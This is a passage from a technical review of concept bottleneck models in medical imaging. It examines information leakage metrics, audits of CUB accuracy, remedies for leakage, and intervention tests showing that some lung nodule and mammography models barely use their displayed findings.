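They also tested concept whitening, a method that aligns chosen units with concepts and removes the correlations between units. The task was to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, with units aligned to "is a 1" and "is a 2". The units passed the method's own purity checks, but a separate network could predict whether the digit was a 1, a 2 or a 3 from any single unit with over 95% accuracy. This happened because uncorrelated units can still depend on each other, and because each unit is a small map of numbers that the purity checks summarise as one number.

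The 95% result is weaker than it looks because the network's final layer receives only an average of each map. The figure measures how much information the maps contain, not how much of it the prediction could use. A more worrying result is that the final layer gave the unit for "1" a weight of 0.874 and the unit for "2" a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally. Anyone who read these weights as an explanation would have been misled, at least in the one trial reported.

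### Measuring leakage

The digit experiments suggest a simple measure, which is the accuracy from predicted concepts minus the best possible accuracy from true ones:

excess accuracy = Acc(ĉ → y) − max Acc(c → y)

The excess is 19 percentage points for the odd and even digits, and about 21 for the raw scores in the dataset with two features. A clearly positive excess on held-out cases means that the concept values contain information the annotations do not. This is not always leakage, because a network may detect spikes that a careless annotator missed. The measure can also miss leakage, because the excess cannot be positive if the true concepts already determine the label, however much the predicted values leak.

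Parisini and colleagues measure the information in the concept values directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here, I is mutual information and H is entropy. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the diagnosis that the predicted value removes, minus the share that the true value removes. In the example at the start of this section, the diagnosis has an entropy of 1 bit, true spiculation shares 0.53 bits with it, and the four predicted values determine it completely. The CTL is therefore (1 − 0.53)/1 = 0.47.

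The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for each pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The score for a pair of concepts is positive if their predicted values contain more information about each other than their true values do. For a whole model, Parisini and colleagues average each score over the concepts. They treat a negative difference as poor concept prediction and set it to zero. A predicted value that has lost some information about its concept and gained the same amount of hidden information about the diagnosis would also score zero, so the score would miss the hidden information.

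To check the scores independently, they replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared the model's accuracy with that of a head trained on true values from the start. The difference, which they call the intervention score, is zero if the model's head handles the true values properly and large if it has come to depend on information that the true values lack. They found pairs of models with almost the same concept accuracy and task accuracy but very different intervention scores.

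| Synthetic dataset | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers, model A | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Three numbers, model B | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes, model A | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes, model B | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Solid shapes, model A | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Solid shapes, model B | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

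This is the clearest evidence that concept agreement cannot detect leakage. Both models for solid shapes predicted every concept correctly, and they differed only in how heavily training had penalised concept errors. Yet one lost two thirds of its accuracy when given the concepts it was supposed to use. The leakage scores identified the worse model in all three pairs.

Over larger sets of models from eight datasets, the correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. The weakest results came from the only medical dataset, 6,498 images of skin lesions with 18 annotated concepts. A correlation of 0.49 means that CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in intervention score between models. CTL still improved on an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which had a correlation of −0.06 on the same images.

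Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance with true concepts proves leakage but good performance does not rule it out, yet they use that performance as the standard for judging their own scores. A modest correlation could therefore mean either that CTL is inaccurate or that it detects leakage the standard misses.

They also used the scores to find out what makes leakage worse. Leakage increased with a weaker penalty for concept errors and with more expressive concept values, such as raw scores instead of probabilities. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a diagnosis head too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising the penalty reduced leakage until it levelled off above zero, and very high penalties sometimes increased it again.

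### A low leakage score from a model that bypasses its concepts

A leakage score near zero does not show that the concepts drove the diagnosis. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, demonstrate this using synthetic data with a known true rule. The task is to sort drawings of fictional robots into two types by features such as head or foot shape. The researchers trained four kinds of concept model on an incomplete list of these features and calculated both leakage scores.

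| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the robot's type from an encoding of the image and does not use its concept values at all. Those values contain no hidden information because the prediction does not depend on them, which is why the model looks almost perfect. The figures come from a single training run, but this explanation rests on the model's design rather than the exact numbers.

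Parallel heads could get a low score for the same reason. CTL and ICL compare predicted concepts with true ones and do not measure how the model reached its diagnosis. They are informative about faithfulness only if the architecture requires the diagnosis to be computed from the concept values alone.

### Where accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Much of the research on bottlenecks uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first tested how accurately the species can be identified from the annotations alone. They trained three kinds of classifier on the true concepts of each photograph, such as wing colour. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while published bottlenecks exceed 70%.

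Part of the explanation is that developers usually train these models on different labels. Following Koh and colleagues, they take a majority vote for each species and give every photograph of that species the same 112 concept values. A bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch still has a label for leg colour. These species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model can therefore score well above 82% on them only by predicting what is typical of the species rather than what is visible. It could recognise the species first and then infer the concepts from it, which reverses the order a bottleneck is supposed to guarantee.

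Saralajew and colleagues then compared a standard bottleneck with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector and passes the vectors to the final head, much as X-Caps does. They checked how much of each model's accuracy they could recover from the concept values it displays.

| Model and training labels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Recovered from soft values | Recovered from yes/no values |
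|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, species-level | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding, species-level | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard, per photograph | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding, per photograph | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With labels for each photograph, the two models have nearly the same concept accuracy. But the embedding model's displayed values don't account for 15 percentage points of its species accuracy. A classifier given the full vectors recovered all 15 points, so the vectors contain information about the species that users never see. Parisini and colleagues cite a related result in which embedding models trained on CUB stayed about as accurate after developers removed up to 90% of the concepts, which suggests that the concepts explain little of the models' accuracy.

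In the standard bottleneck, almost all of the excess information is in the displayed concept values. To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and colleagues trained models that compute each concept from a small patch of the photograph, so that the value for "red wing" cannot depend on the whole bird.

| Part of the image available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept values |
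|---|---|---|
| Most or all of it | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Using patches of 33 pixels instead of the whole image lowered concept accuracy by about 5 points and species accuracy by about 29 points, to near the 37.5% achievable from the true concepts. Training the patch model jointly on species raised species accuracy back to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

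Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have limits. A single paid annotator labelled each photograph, so 37.5% is a rough reference point rather than an upper limit, and the patch models differ from the others in more than patch size. Small patches also miss some genuine evidence, such as the shape of a wing. But noisy labels alone would not explain why restricting the view reduces species accuracy so much more than concept accuracy. Checking whether a concept value comes from the right part of an image requires separate tests.

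### Concepts added to a finished network

Some developers add a bottleneck to an already trained network. This post-hoc bottleneck projects the network's latent features onto one direction for each concept and uses the results to make a diagnosis. Tushar and colleagues' lung nodule model works roughly like this. The directions come from a separate annotated collection or from labels generated by a vision-language model.

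High diagnostic accuracy is weak evidence that these directions represent the named concepts, because random directions can do about as well, as they did on the handwritten digits. Post-hoc bottlenecks have two problems of their own. If the annotated collection differs from the images on which doctors will use the model, a direction that captured spiculation in the collection may capture something else in the doctors' images. If the vision-language model makes systematic mistakes, such as calling every large nodule spiculated, the projection will learn them. Diagnostic accuracy may not drop in either case, so developers have to test the concept values separately.

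Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage in such models by rounding the model's own concept values to "yes" or "no" and feeding the rounded answers back in. Every displayed finding stays the same, so a model that used only the findings should make the same predictions. A standard bottleneck trained on the correct concepts passed. On the robots selected for the test, its accuracy did not change with its own rounded answers and rose by 25.4 points with the true values. When a vision-language model had supplied the concept labels, the bottleneck's accuracy fell by 11.3 points with its own rounded answers and by 14.7 with the true values. With two other automatically chosen lists of concepts, accuracy fell by 7.8 points for one and 5.2 for the other, whether the model was given its own rounded answers or the true values. Rounding had removed information that these models relied on, and the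 correct findings could not replace it.

They found a similar contrast on Derm7pt, the skin lesion collection with seven clinical criteria. Before any corrections, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 69.0% for the bottleneck trained on clinicians' annotations and 69.7% for the one with automatically labelled concepts. Correcting every concept raised the first model's accuracy to 83.8%. The second model's accuracy fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections per lesion and was 68.8% after every concept was corrected.

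### Remedies and what they cost

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The loss rewards each unit for encoding its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In principle, a single unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

The remedy adds a third term to the loss. A small extra function predicts each unit's value from the true concept alone, and training penalises the part of the value it cannot predict. Two nodules with the same spiculation should then have the same spiculation unit value, apart from random noise.

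Results on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, show that a standard bottleneck's task accuracy can depend heavily on leakage. The task was to recognise an object as one of four shapes, and the concepts described its colour and size, which reveal almost nothing about shape. The standard bottleneck predicted every concept and every shape correctly. With the strictest version of the new penalty, concept accuracy stayed at 100%, but shape accuracy fell to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Standard training also kept information that was useless for the task, such as the viewing angle.

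The penalty reduced accuracy much less on CUB, where species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. But it also removed less hidden information. Almudévar and colleagues measured how far the units reduced uncertainty about bird attributes that were not on the concept list, and this dropped only from 3.8% to 2.4%. They argue that lower task accuracy should not count against the method, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. They are right if the purpose is explanation, but a hospital using the method would still have to accept more wrong diagnoses.

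The simplest remedy is to pass only hard (yes-or-no) concept values to the diagnosis head, which removes the distance from the decision boundary. Training the head independently, on the experts' own values, also prevents it from learning to use hidden information. How much performance this loses depends on how complete the list of concepts is. On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues lost very little with independent training. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck had 47.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a model that allowed leakage.

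Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to avoid this price. Their model, f-CBM, classifies pairs of images and texts. Its training loss includes an estimate of concepts-task leakage:

L_leak = ([Î(ĉᵢ, y) − Î(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))²

The hats on I mark estimates that change smoothly with the concept values, which training requires. Because the difference is squared, the penalty also applies when a predicted concept contains less information about the task than the true one. f-CBM also replaces the usual weighted sum in the final head with a learned curve for each concept. The finding that an overly simple head encourages leakage motivated this change, and a user can still plot and read each curve.

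Moreau and colleagues report that f-CBM greatly reduces leakage while matching the accuracy of ordinary networks, and offers the best compromise among the methods they compared. There are three reasons to be cautious about applying this to medicine. In their main dataset of news articles, a standard joint bottleneck was already 98.1% accurate, against 98.5% for a network with no bottleneck, so there was little accuracy to lose. The "true" concept values were similarity scores from other models, not human annotations. The loss is applied to one concept at a time, so it could miss information that the model spreads over several values.

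### Whether yes/no concepts can leak

Parisini and colleagues hold that a bottleneck with hard concepts and independent training has no leakage by definition, and in their experiments both scores were close to zero for such models. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded the opposite from their experiment with random concepts, in which 100 meaningless yes/no values predicted whether a number was odd or even with 78% accuracy.

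These claims conflict less than they seem to. CTL measures only what predicted values add beyond the true values, and the 78% came from the true values of the random concepts, so CTL would be zero here. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that a list of yes/no answers can identify an image regardless of what the answers mean. CUB's species-level labels have the same property, because if each species has its own pattern of 112 answers, the pattern identifies the species. Rounding the predicted values lowered the recovered accuracy of the models in the audit by less than one percentage point.

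Even by the definition that Parisini and colleagues use, hard concepts can leak. In the example of the 100 nodules, a concept head trained only on spiculation labels might use size instead, because size is easier to measure. It would output "spiculated" for every large nodule and "not spiculated" for every small one, and be right for 90 of the 100. These yes/no values would match the diagnosis perfectly, while true spiculation would match it only 90% of the time. The CTL would be 0.47, the same as for the soft values.

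Hard concepts can leak information only where their yes/no values disagree with the annotations. If the two agree in every case, they contain the same information. High agreement therefore limits leakage from hard concepts, but not from soft ones. Medical models seldom come near perfect agreement, so there is usually room for systematic errors that favour the diagnosis.

The CUB audit contains a probable example. For the standard bottleneck trained on labels for each photograph, the rounded concept values identified the species 52.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the true values. Some of this gap may reflect annotators' mistakes, and the model was trained jointly, so this is not a clean test of the model Parisini and colleagues have in mind. Still, rounding clearly did not reduce the values to what the annotators had recorded.

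### Whether leakage is always harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list must lose some accuracy. Some leakage is therefore necessary, and developers should aim to control it.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation of each concept consists of a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. R stands for all the remainders, X for the image, C for the true concepts, Y for the diagnosis and Ĉ₋ᵢ for the representations of the other concepts.

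- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything in the image that helps with the diagnosis and is missing from the concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What concept i itself contributes to the diagnosis sits in the part that the user can change.

To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the diagnostic error when every concept is set to its true value. The paper proves that this term favours sufficiency. For localisation, it offers only a hypothesis, supported by experiments, that networks tend to learn the simpler solution.

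The main example is the hybrid model that reached 73.3%, which has 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units and was trained on the shortened CUB list. Its average AUC for the concepts was almost the same as the independently trained bottleneck's (93.7% and 93.9%), and it responded well to corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for a species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0.

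This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond sensibly when a doctor corrects a finding, but it is much weaker evidence that the named concepts explain the predictions. The comparison covers only the largest weights, and the small weights of 500 unnamed units can add up. If the top five concepts each had a weight of 1 and each unnamed unit had a weight of 0.05, the unnamed units together could move the output five times as far as those five concepts. The accuracy figures also suggest that the unnamed units matter a great deal, since the hybrid model gained 26 percentage points from something other than its 22 concepts.

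Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model only partly explains its predictions, but replies that a bottleneck without leakage has the same incomplete list of concepts and is less accurate. Parisini and colleagues conclude instead that if nobody can supply the missing concepts, the task does not suit a concept-based approach, because a clinician cannot supervise reasoning that depends on hidden information.

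Which of them is right depends partly on what the concepts are for. A clinic that mainly wants accurate diagnoses and the option of correcting a finding has little reason to reject benign leakage. But if the model displays "malignant, spiculation 4" as its reason, a doctor needs to know how much of the diagnosis came from elsewhere. Saralajew and colleagues take a position between the two. They ask developers to identify the sources of extra accuracy before crediting the concepts, though not to remove them all. Developers would do this by reporting how much of the accuracy they can recover from the displayed values and how much the true annotations would support.

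## Changing the explanation to see whether the diagnosis changes

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another and recomputes the diagnosis while the rest of the model stays fixed. Suppose a model outputs "malignant, spiculation 4", and someone changes the 4 to a 1. If the probability of malignancy stays the same, the spiculation score had little or no influence on that diagnosis. The scan, including the nodule's size, is unchanged, so a common cause cannot make the result misleading, as it can with a correlation.

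In a model with parallel heads, changing the explanation can never change the diagnosis. In a strict bottleneck, changing it mainly tests whether each value affects the diagnosis as its name suggests. The test is most informative for hybrid models, because their architecture alone doesn't show whether the diagnosis depends on the explanation.

### What to measure and what to substitute

For each of n test cases, let pᵢ be the predicted probability of malignancy before the intervention and p̃ᵢ the probability after it. Researchers mostly report these results:

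- Mean absolute change = (1/n) Σ |p̃ᵢ − pᵢ|
- Share of diagnoses flipped = (number of cases that cross the decision threshold) / n
- Change in accuracy = accuracy after the intervention − accuracy before it. Some studies use AUC or average error instead.

These measures can disagree. In the hypothetical example below, the model outputs "malignant" at a probability of 0.5 or more.

| Nodule | Truth | Before | After | Effect on the diagnosis |
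|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Malignant | 0.9 | 0.7 | None |
| B | Malignant | 0.6 | 0.4 | Right to wrong |
| C | Malignant | 0.4 | 0.6 | Wrong to right |
| D | Benign | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

Changing the finding flipped half the diagnoses, with a mean absolute change of 0.15, but accuracy stayed at 75%. Reporting only accuracy can therefore hide a strong dependence on the finding.

Another approach is to count how many findings must change before the diagnosis does. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which describes a method for debugging medical imaging models, ranks the findings by how steeply the output responds to each. It then pushes the top-ranked values towards "present" or "absent", one after another, until the diagnosis changes.

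The result also depends on the substitute values:

- Zeros remove the concept information, but they may be values that the diagnosis head never met in training.
- Averages over all patients are more realistic. They remove whatever was specific to this patient.
- Shuffled values give each patient another patient's findings. Each set of findings is realistic, but it belongs to the wrong scan.
- Expert values correct the model's mistakes, so they also show whether better findings lead to better diagnoses.

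Setting concept values to zero does not by itself show that they mean what their names say. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports a test that set every concept score above 0.1 to zero. Diagnostic AUC fell from 86.7% to 70.2%, and accuracy from 72.9% to 56.4%. The paper concludes that the classifier relies strongly on its predicted concepts. The diagnosis clearly depends on those values, but a bottleneck whose spiculation value mostly encoded size would also lose accuracy if that value were set to zero.

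### Correcting findings on knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues made interventions a standard test for concept bottlenecks. Their knee X-ray model predicts ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and computes an arthritis grade from them. To simulate a radiologist correcting the model, they replaced predicted findings with the annotated ones. They began with the finding whose correction had helped most on a separate validation set, then added the others in order.

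Correcting two findings reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The test set had 11,320 knee images from 1,295 people. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but say showing this would take careful studies with people.

The improvement shows that the grade responds sensibly to the findings, but its size probably makes the model look better than it is. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so each correction gives the model part of the answer. The way the data were collected may also inflate the improvement. Except for joint space narrowing, radiologists assessed the findings only in people who had arthritis of at least grade 2 in one knee at some visit. Everyone else received a zero, so a corrected bone spur value above zero also reveals that the person is in the group with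 arthritis.

Comparisons between models are more informative about concept agreement. When all ten findings came from the annotations, the independently trained bottleneck had a lower error than the sequential and joint ones, although it had done slightly worse before any corrections. Its diagnosis head had been trained on experts' values, so the corrected findings were the kind of input it had learned from. A joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts did slightly worse when it received the correct findings.

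Koh and colleagues also replaced the diagnosis head, a small three-layer network, with a weighted sum. Corrections then helped less, even though the models had been about equally accurate on the findings and the grade. They could not explain the difference, but concluded that accuracy on the concepts and the task is not enough to predict how a model will respond to corrections. The leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues predict the response somewhat better, but making the corrections tests it directly.

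### A lung nodule model that barely uses its findings

Ali and colleagues tried all four kinds of substitute on DS-HCBN, the hybrid model they published in September 2026. The network takes as input a 64 mm cube of the CT scan around a nodule and a 96 mm cube that shows more of the surrounding lung. It combines them into 256 latent features, from which the concept heads predict all eight LIDC-IDRI characteristics.

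The predictions form a list of 16 numbers: six ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, four probabilities for the types of internal structure and six for the types of calcification. One part of the diagnosis head computes a score from the latent features, and another computes a score from these 16 numbers. The model adds the two:

l = l_latent + g × l_concept

P(malignant) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the concept score counts. It starts at about 0.35, and training adjusts it.

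The test set contained 158 nodules from 89 patients. Based on radiologists' average ratings, 47 were malignant and 111 benign, and the study excluded nodules with intermediate ratings. The model's AUC was 94.4%. At a threshold of 0.23, set using validation data, it correctly classified 87% of the malignant nodules and 87% of the benign ones.

The predicted findings also looked fairly accurate. For the six rated concepts, they were within one point of the radiologists' ratings for 84% to 94% of the nodules. Agreement looked weaker when measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which ranged from 0.19 for sphericity to 0.57 for subtlety, with 0.52 for spiculation.

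Ali and colleagues then replaced the 16 numbers but kept the latent features and all the model's weights unchanged. They repeated the shuffling 20 times.

| Concept values | AUC | Mean absolute change in probability | Diagnoses flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 94.35% | – | – |
| Zeros | 94.36% | 0.00247 | 0 |
| Averages | 94.36% | 0.00022 | 0 |
| Shuffled between nodules | 94.34% | 0.00032 | 0 |
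| Radiologists' ratings | 94.36% | 0.00031 | 0 |

Replacing the model's predicted findings with the radiologists' findings changed the probability of malignancy by only 0.0003 on average. Giving each nodule the findings of a different nodule had no more effect, so the change wasn't small because the predicted findings were already nearly right. Replacing them with zeros had the largest effect, perhaps because zeros are impossible values for the two categorical characteristics, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

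The sum in the diagnosis head explains how this can happen. A small change in l changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. At the threshold of 0.23, a change of 0.0003 in the probability corresponds to a change of about 0.0017 in l. Lowering a nodule's probability from 0.30 to the threshold would take a change in l of about 0.36, roughly 200 times as large. Either the gate had nearly closed or the concept score was almost the same for every nodule, and in both cases the latent score determined the diagnosis.

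A doctor who saw "malignant, spiculation 4" from this model would therefore see a fairly accurate spiculation score that had almost no influence on the diagnosis. The spikes themselves may still have influenced it, because the latent features could contain information about them and the intervention left those features unchanged.

In the same study, the average concept error was higher for nodules that the model misclassified (0.182) than for the others (0.130; p = 0.003). A likely reason is that some nodules are hard to assess, so the model tends to get both the findings and the diagnosis wrong. Without the interventions, a reader might conclude that wrong findings had led to wrong diagnoses.

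### What the concepts contributed during training

Ali and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of its parts and compared them on 162 validation nodules. For each version, they chose the threshold that gave the highest specificity while detecting at least 90% of the malignant nodules.

| Version | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.21% | 89.5% |
| Latent score only | 95.29% | 91.2% |
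| Concept score only | 94.37% | 80.7% |
| No training on concept labels | 90.63% | 72.8% |

Removing the concept score made no meaningful difference, which is consistent with the intervention results. The full model and the version with only the latent score differed in specificity by two benign nodules out of 114.

The version with only the concept score is more surprising, because its AUC was less than one percentage point lower. The 16 numbers evidently can support a good diagnosis, though some of their information may be leakage, since they are soft values. The full model also had these numbers but hardly used them. Its latent features already contained the information needed for the diagnosis, so using the concepts as well would have added little during training. Showing that a diagnosis can be computed from the findings is therefore weak evidence that the model computed it that way.

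Training on the concept labels did seem to help, since the AUC fell by 4.6 percentage points without it. Ali and colleagues conclude that the concepts are useful mainly because learning them improves the latent features, and they describe the model as "concept-guided" rather than as a strict bottleneck. Koh and colleagues' bird network with parallel heads had benefited in the same way.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than that from the interventions. Each version was trained only once, from the same random seed, and such small validation sets give unstable results. When Ali and colleagues changed only the size of the larger cube, specificity fell from 89.5% to between 69% and 75%, about as far as it fell without concept labels. The AUC never dropped below 93.1% in those trials, so the fall to 90.6% is probably not just noise, but establishing its size would require repeated training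 runs.

The interventions do not have this problem, because they measure what one finished model does. However, another training run might produce a model that relies more on its concepts. And although no diagnosis flipped among 158 nodules, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or somewhat higher because some nodules came from the same patients.

### Supplying the right findings to a mammography model

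In *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task*, Shimaya (2026) found a similar result in breast imaging, with one exception. The models mark suspicious masses on mammograms and estimate whether each is malignant, and biopsies provide the true diagnoses. In the hybrid version, the diagnosis head receives the image features and a predicted property of the mass. Shimaya trained a separate model for each property, then replaced the predicted property with its annotated value on 361 test images.

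The accuracy measure is average precision, which rewards a model for marking malignant masses and penalises it for marking anything else. A mark counts as correct if it overlaps the annotated mass enough. A perfect score is 100.

| Property supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Margin | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Distortion | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| BI-RADS assessment | 61.6 | 68.9 |

Supplying the true shape, margin or distortion made almost no difference. Shimaya attributes this kind of result to the image features, which stay the same and dominate the input to the diagnosis head.

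Correcting distortion may have had little effect simply because few predictions were wrong. In the matching models with parallel heads, the distortion prediction was wrong for only 16 of 280 masses, and the hybrid model may have made similarly few mistakes. This cannot explain the result for margin, where the prediction was wrong for 158 of 270 masses. Replacing that many values should have had a visible effect if the diagnosis depended much on them.

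The BI-RADS assessment is the exception, but it is the radiologist's overall judgment of how suspicious the mass looks, and hardly a finding. Supplying it gives the model an expert's opinion of the diagnosis, and the model becomes more accurate. This shows that the hybrid design can use information from its auxiliary task, but not that the model uses the visible properties a doctor would want as reasons.

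These results cover only accuracy, so some probabilities may have changed in ways that cancelled out. A mean absolute change like the one Ali and colleagues report would show whether they did.

### Feedback for models with parallel heads

Shimaya also developed a way for radiologists to correct a model with parallel heads, where replacing a finding has no effect. The method, multi-task gradient assist, changes the latent features instead:

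1. The model predicts a property, such as "ill-defined margin", and a malignancy score.
2. The radiologist supplies a different value, such as "spiculated margin".
3. The method calculates the error between the two values and finds the direction in which the latent features would have to move to reduce it.
4. It moves the features a small step in that direction and recomputes the malignancy score from them.

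In symbols, z′ = z − α∇L(ĉ, c̃), where c̃ is the radiologist's value, L is the concept error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the latent features, and α is the step size. The model's weights do not change.

As a control, Shimaya supplied randomly chosen values. If these had improved the diagnosis as much as correct ones, the content of the feedback would not have mattered. The table shows average precision on the mammograms and on CT slices from LIDC-IDRI, where the task was to find nodules that radiologists considered highly suspicious.

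| Property supplied | No feedback | Correct feedback | Random feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram: shape | 59.2 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Mammogram: margin | 63.2 | 64.7 | 63.2 |
| Mammogram: distortion | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Mammogram: BI-RADS assessment | 62.4 | 69.8 | 62.2 |
| CT: calcification | 55.6 | 56.1 | 49.4 |
| CT: margin | 54.9 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| CT: lobulation | 57.4 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| CT: spiculation | 58.1 | 59.6 | 52.6 |
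| CT: texture | 57.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 |

The content of the feedback clearly matters. Correct feedback helped in every row except shape, though most gains were small. Random feedback never helped much, and it made results considerably worse for two of the CT properties.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the original diagnosis used the concept. The model had already computed that diagnosis without the concept value, and the method then changed the features that both heads share. For two simple heads that each take a weighted sum of the latent features, with weights w_c for the concept and w_d for the diagnosis, the effect on the diagnosis score is:

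change = α (c̃ − ĉ) (w_c · w_d)

The last factor measures how much the two heads rely on the same latent features. Suppose the features are size and spikes, and the diagnosis head gives size a weight of 1 and spikes a weight of 0. The concept head, which predicts spiculation, gives spikes a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5, because large nodules tend to be spiculated. It outputs 0.2, and a radiologist corrects this to 1. With a step size of 1, the correction raises the spikes feature by 0.8 and the size feature by 0.4, so the malignancy score also rises by 0.4. Feedback about spikes has changed the diagnosis even though the diagnosis head gives them no weight.

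Accuracy can improve in such a case because spiculated nodules are more often malignant and the radiologist has supplied new information. The method may therefore be useful in a clinic even if it doesn't show why the model made its original diagnosis.

In a model that predicted margin, distortion and the BI-RADS assessment together, even confirming a predicted BI-RADS category of 4 raised the malignancy score by 0.10 on average. Shimaya warns that the method can rely too much on human feedback, and shows a benign mass whose score rose because the correct finding was one that suggests cancer. Feedback might also leave the features no longer matching the image. Shimaya expects the gradient to prevent this by selecting the relevant features, provided the step size is reasonable. All the feedback came from the datasets' annotations, so the study does not show how the method would work with real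 radiologists, who disagree with one another.

### Combinations of findings that do not occur

An intervention can give the diagnosis head an input unlike any in its training data. For example, lowering a nodule's spiculation from 5 to 1 while keeping "poorly defined margin" and "marked lobulation" may produce a combination that rarely occurs in patients. The model's response to that combination may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary nodules.

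Even a single replacement value can be unnatural, because many bottlenecks pass on raw scores, which have no fixed value for "present". In the bird task, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They suspected that this arbitrary choice made corrections less effective. When they trained a joint model to pass on probabilities instead, corrections became more effective, but the model's error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

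They also corrected related bird concepts together, since reporting that a wing is red implies that it is not black. Medical findings are seldom linked this clearly. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that a user can edit the image to add or remove a finding instead of changing a concept value inside the model. This lets the model update everything that depends on the finding, but it tests the concept predictor and the editing method as well as the diagnosis head.

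Hybrid models have a further problem, because a correction usually leaves the latent features unchanged. If a doctor changes spiculation from "present" to "absent", the latent path may still contain the information that the nodule has spikes. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this with a model that learns how its concepts and its unnamed units vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model also adjusts the units related to it. With one concept and one unnamed unit, the adjustment is:

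new unit value = old value + (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in the concept

If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, lowering the concept score by 2 lowers the unit's value by 1.2. With many concepts and units, the same rule uses matrices.

Experiments on photographs of birds and animals suggest that this design recovers accuracy lost to an incomplete list of concepts and still responds to corrections. But a larger response is harder to interpret as a test of the explanation, because part of it comes from adjusting units that the model originally computed from the image. The response therefore does not measure how much the displayed concept contributed to the original diagnosis.

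### Corrections that make the diagnosis worse

A doctor is unlikely to check every finding, so most corrections in practice would be partial. Partial corrections can do harm even when correcting everything would help. The accuracy of the skin lesion model with automatically labelled concepts dropped sharply after one or two corrections per lesion, but almost recovered when every concept was corrected.

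Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied this problem in hybrid models. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as the resulting increase in the average loss:

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss with no corrections

The harm is positive if the corrections make the predictions worse.

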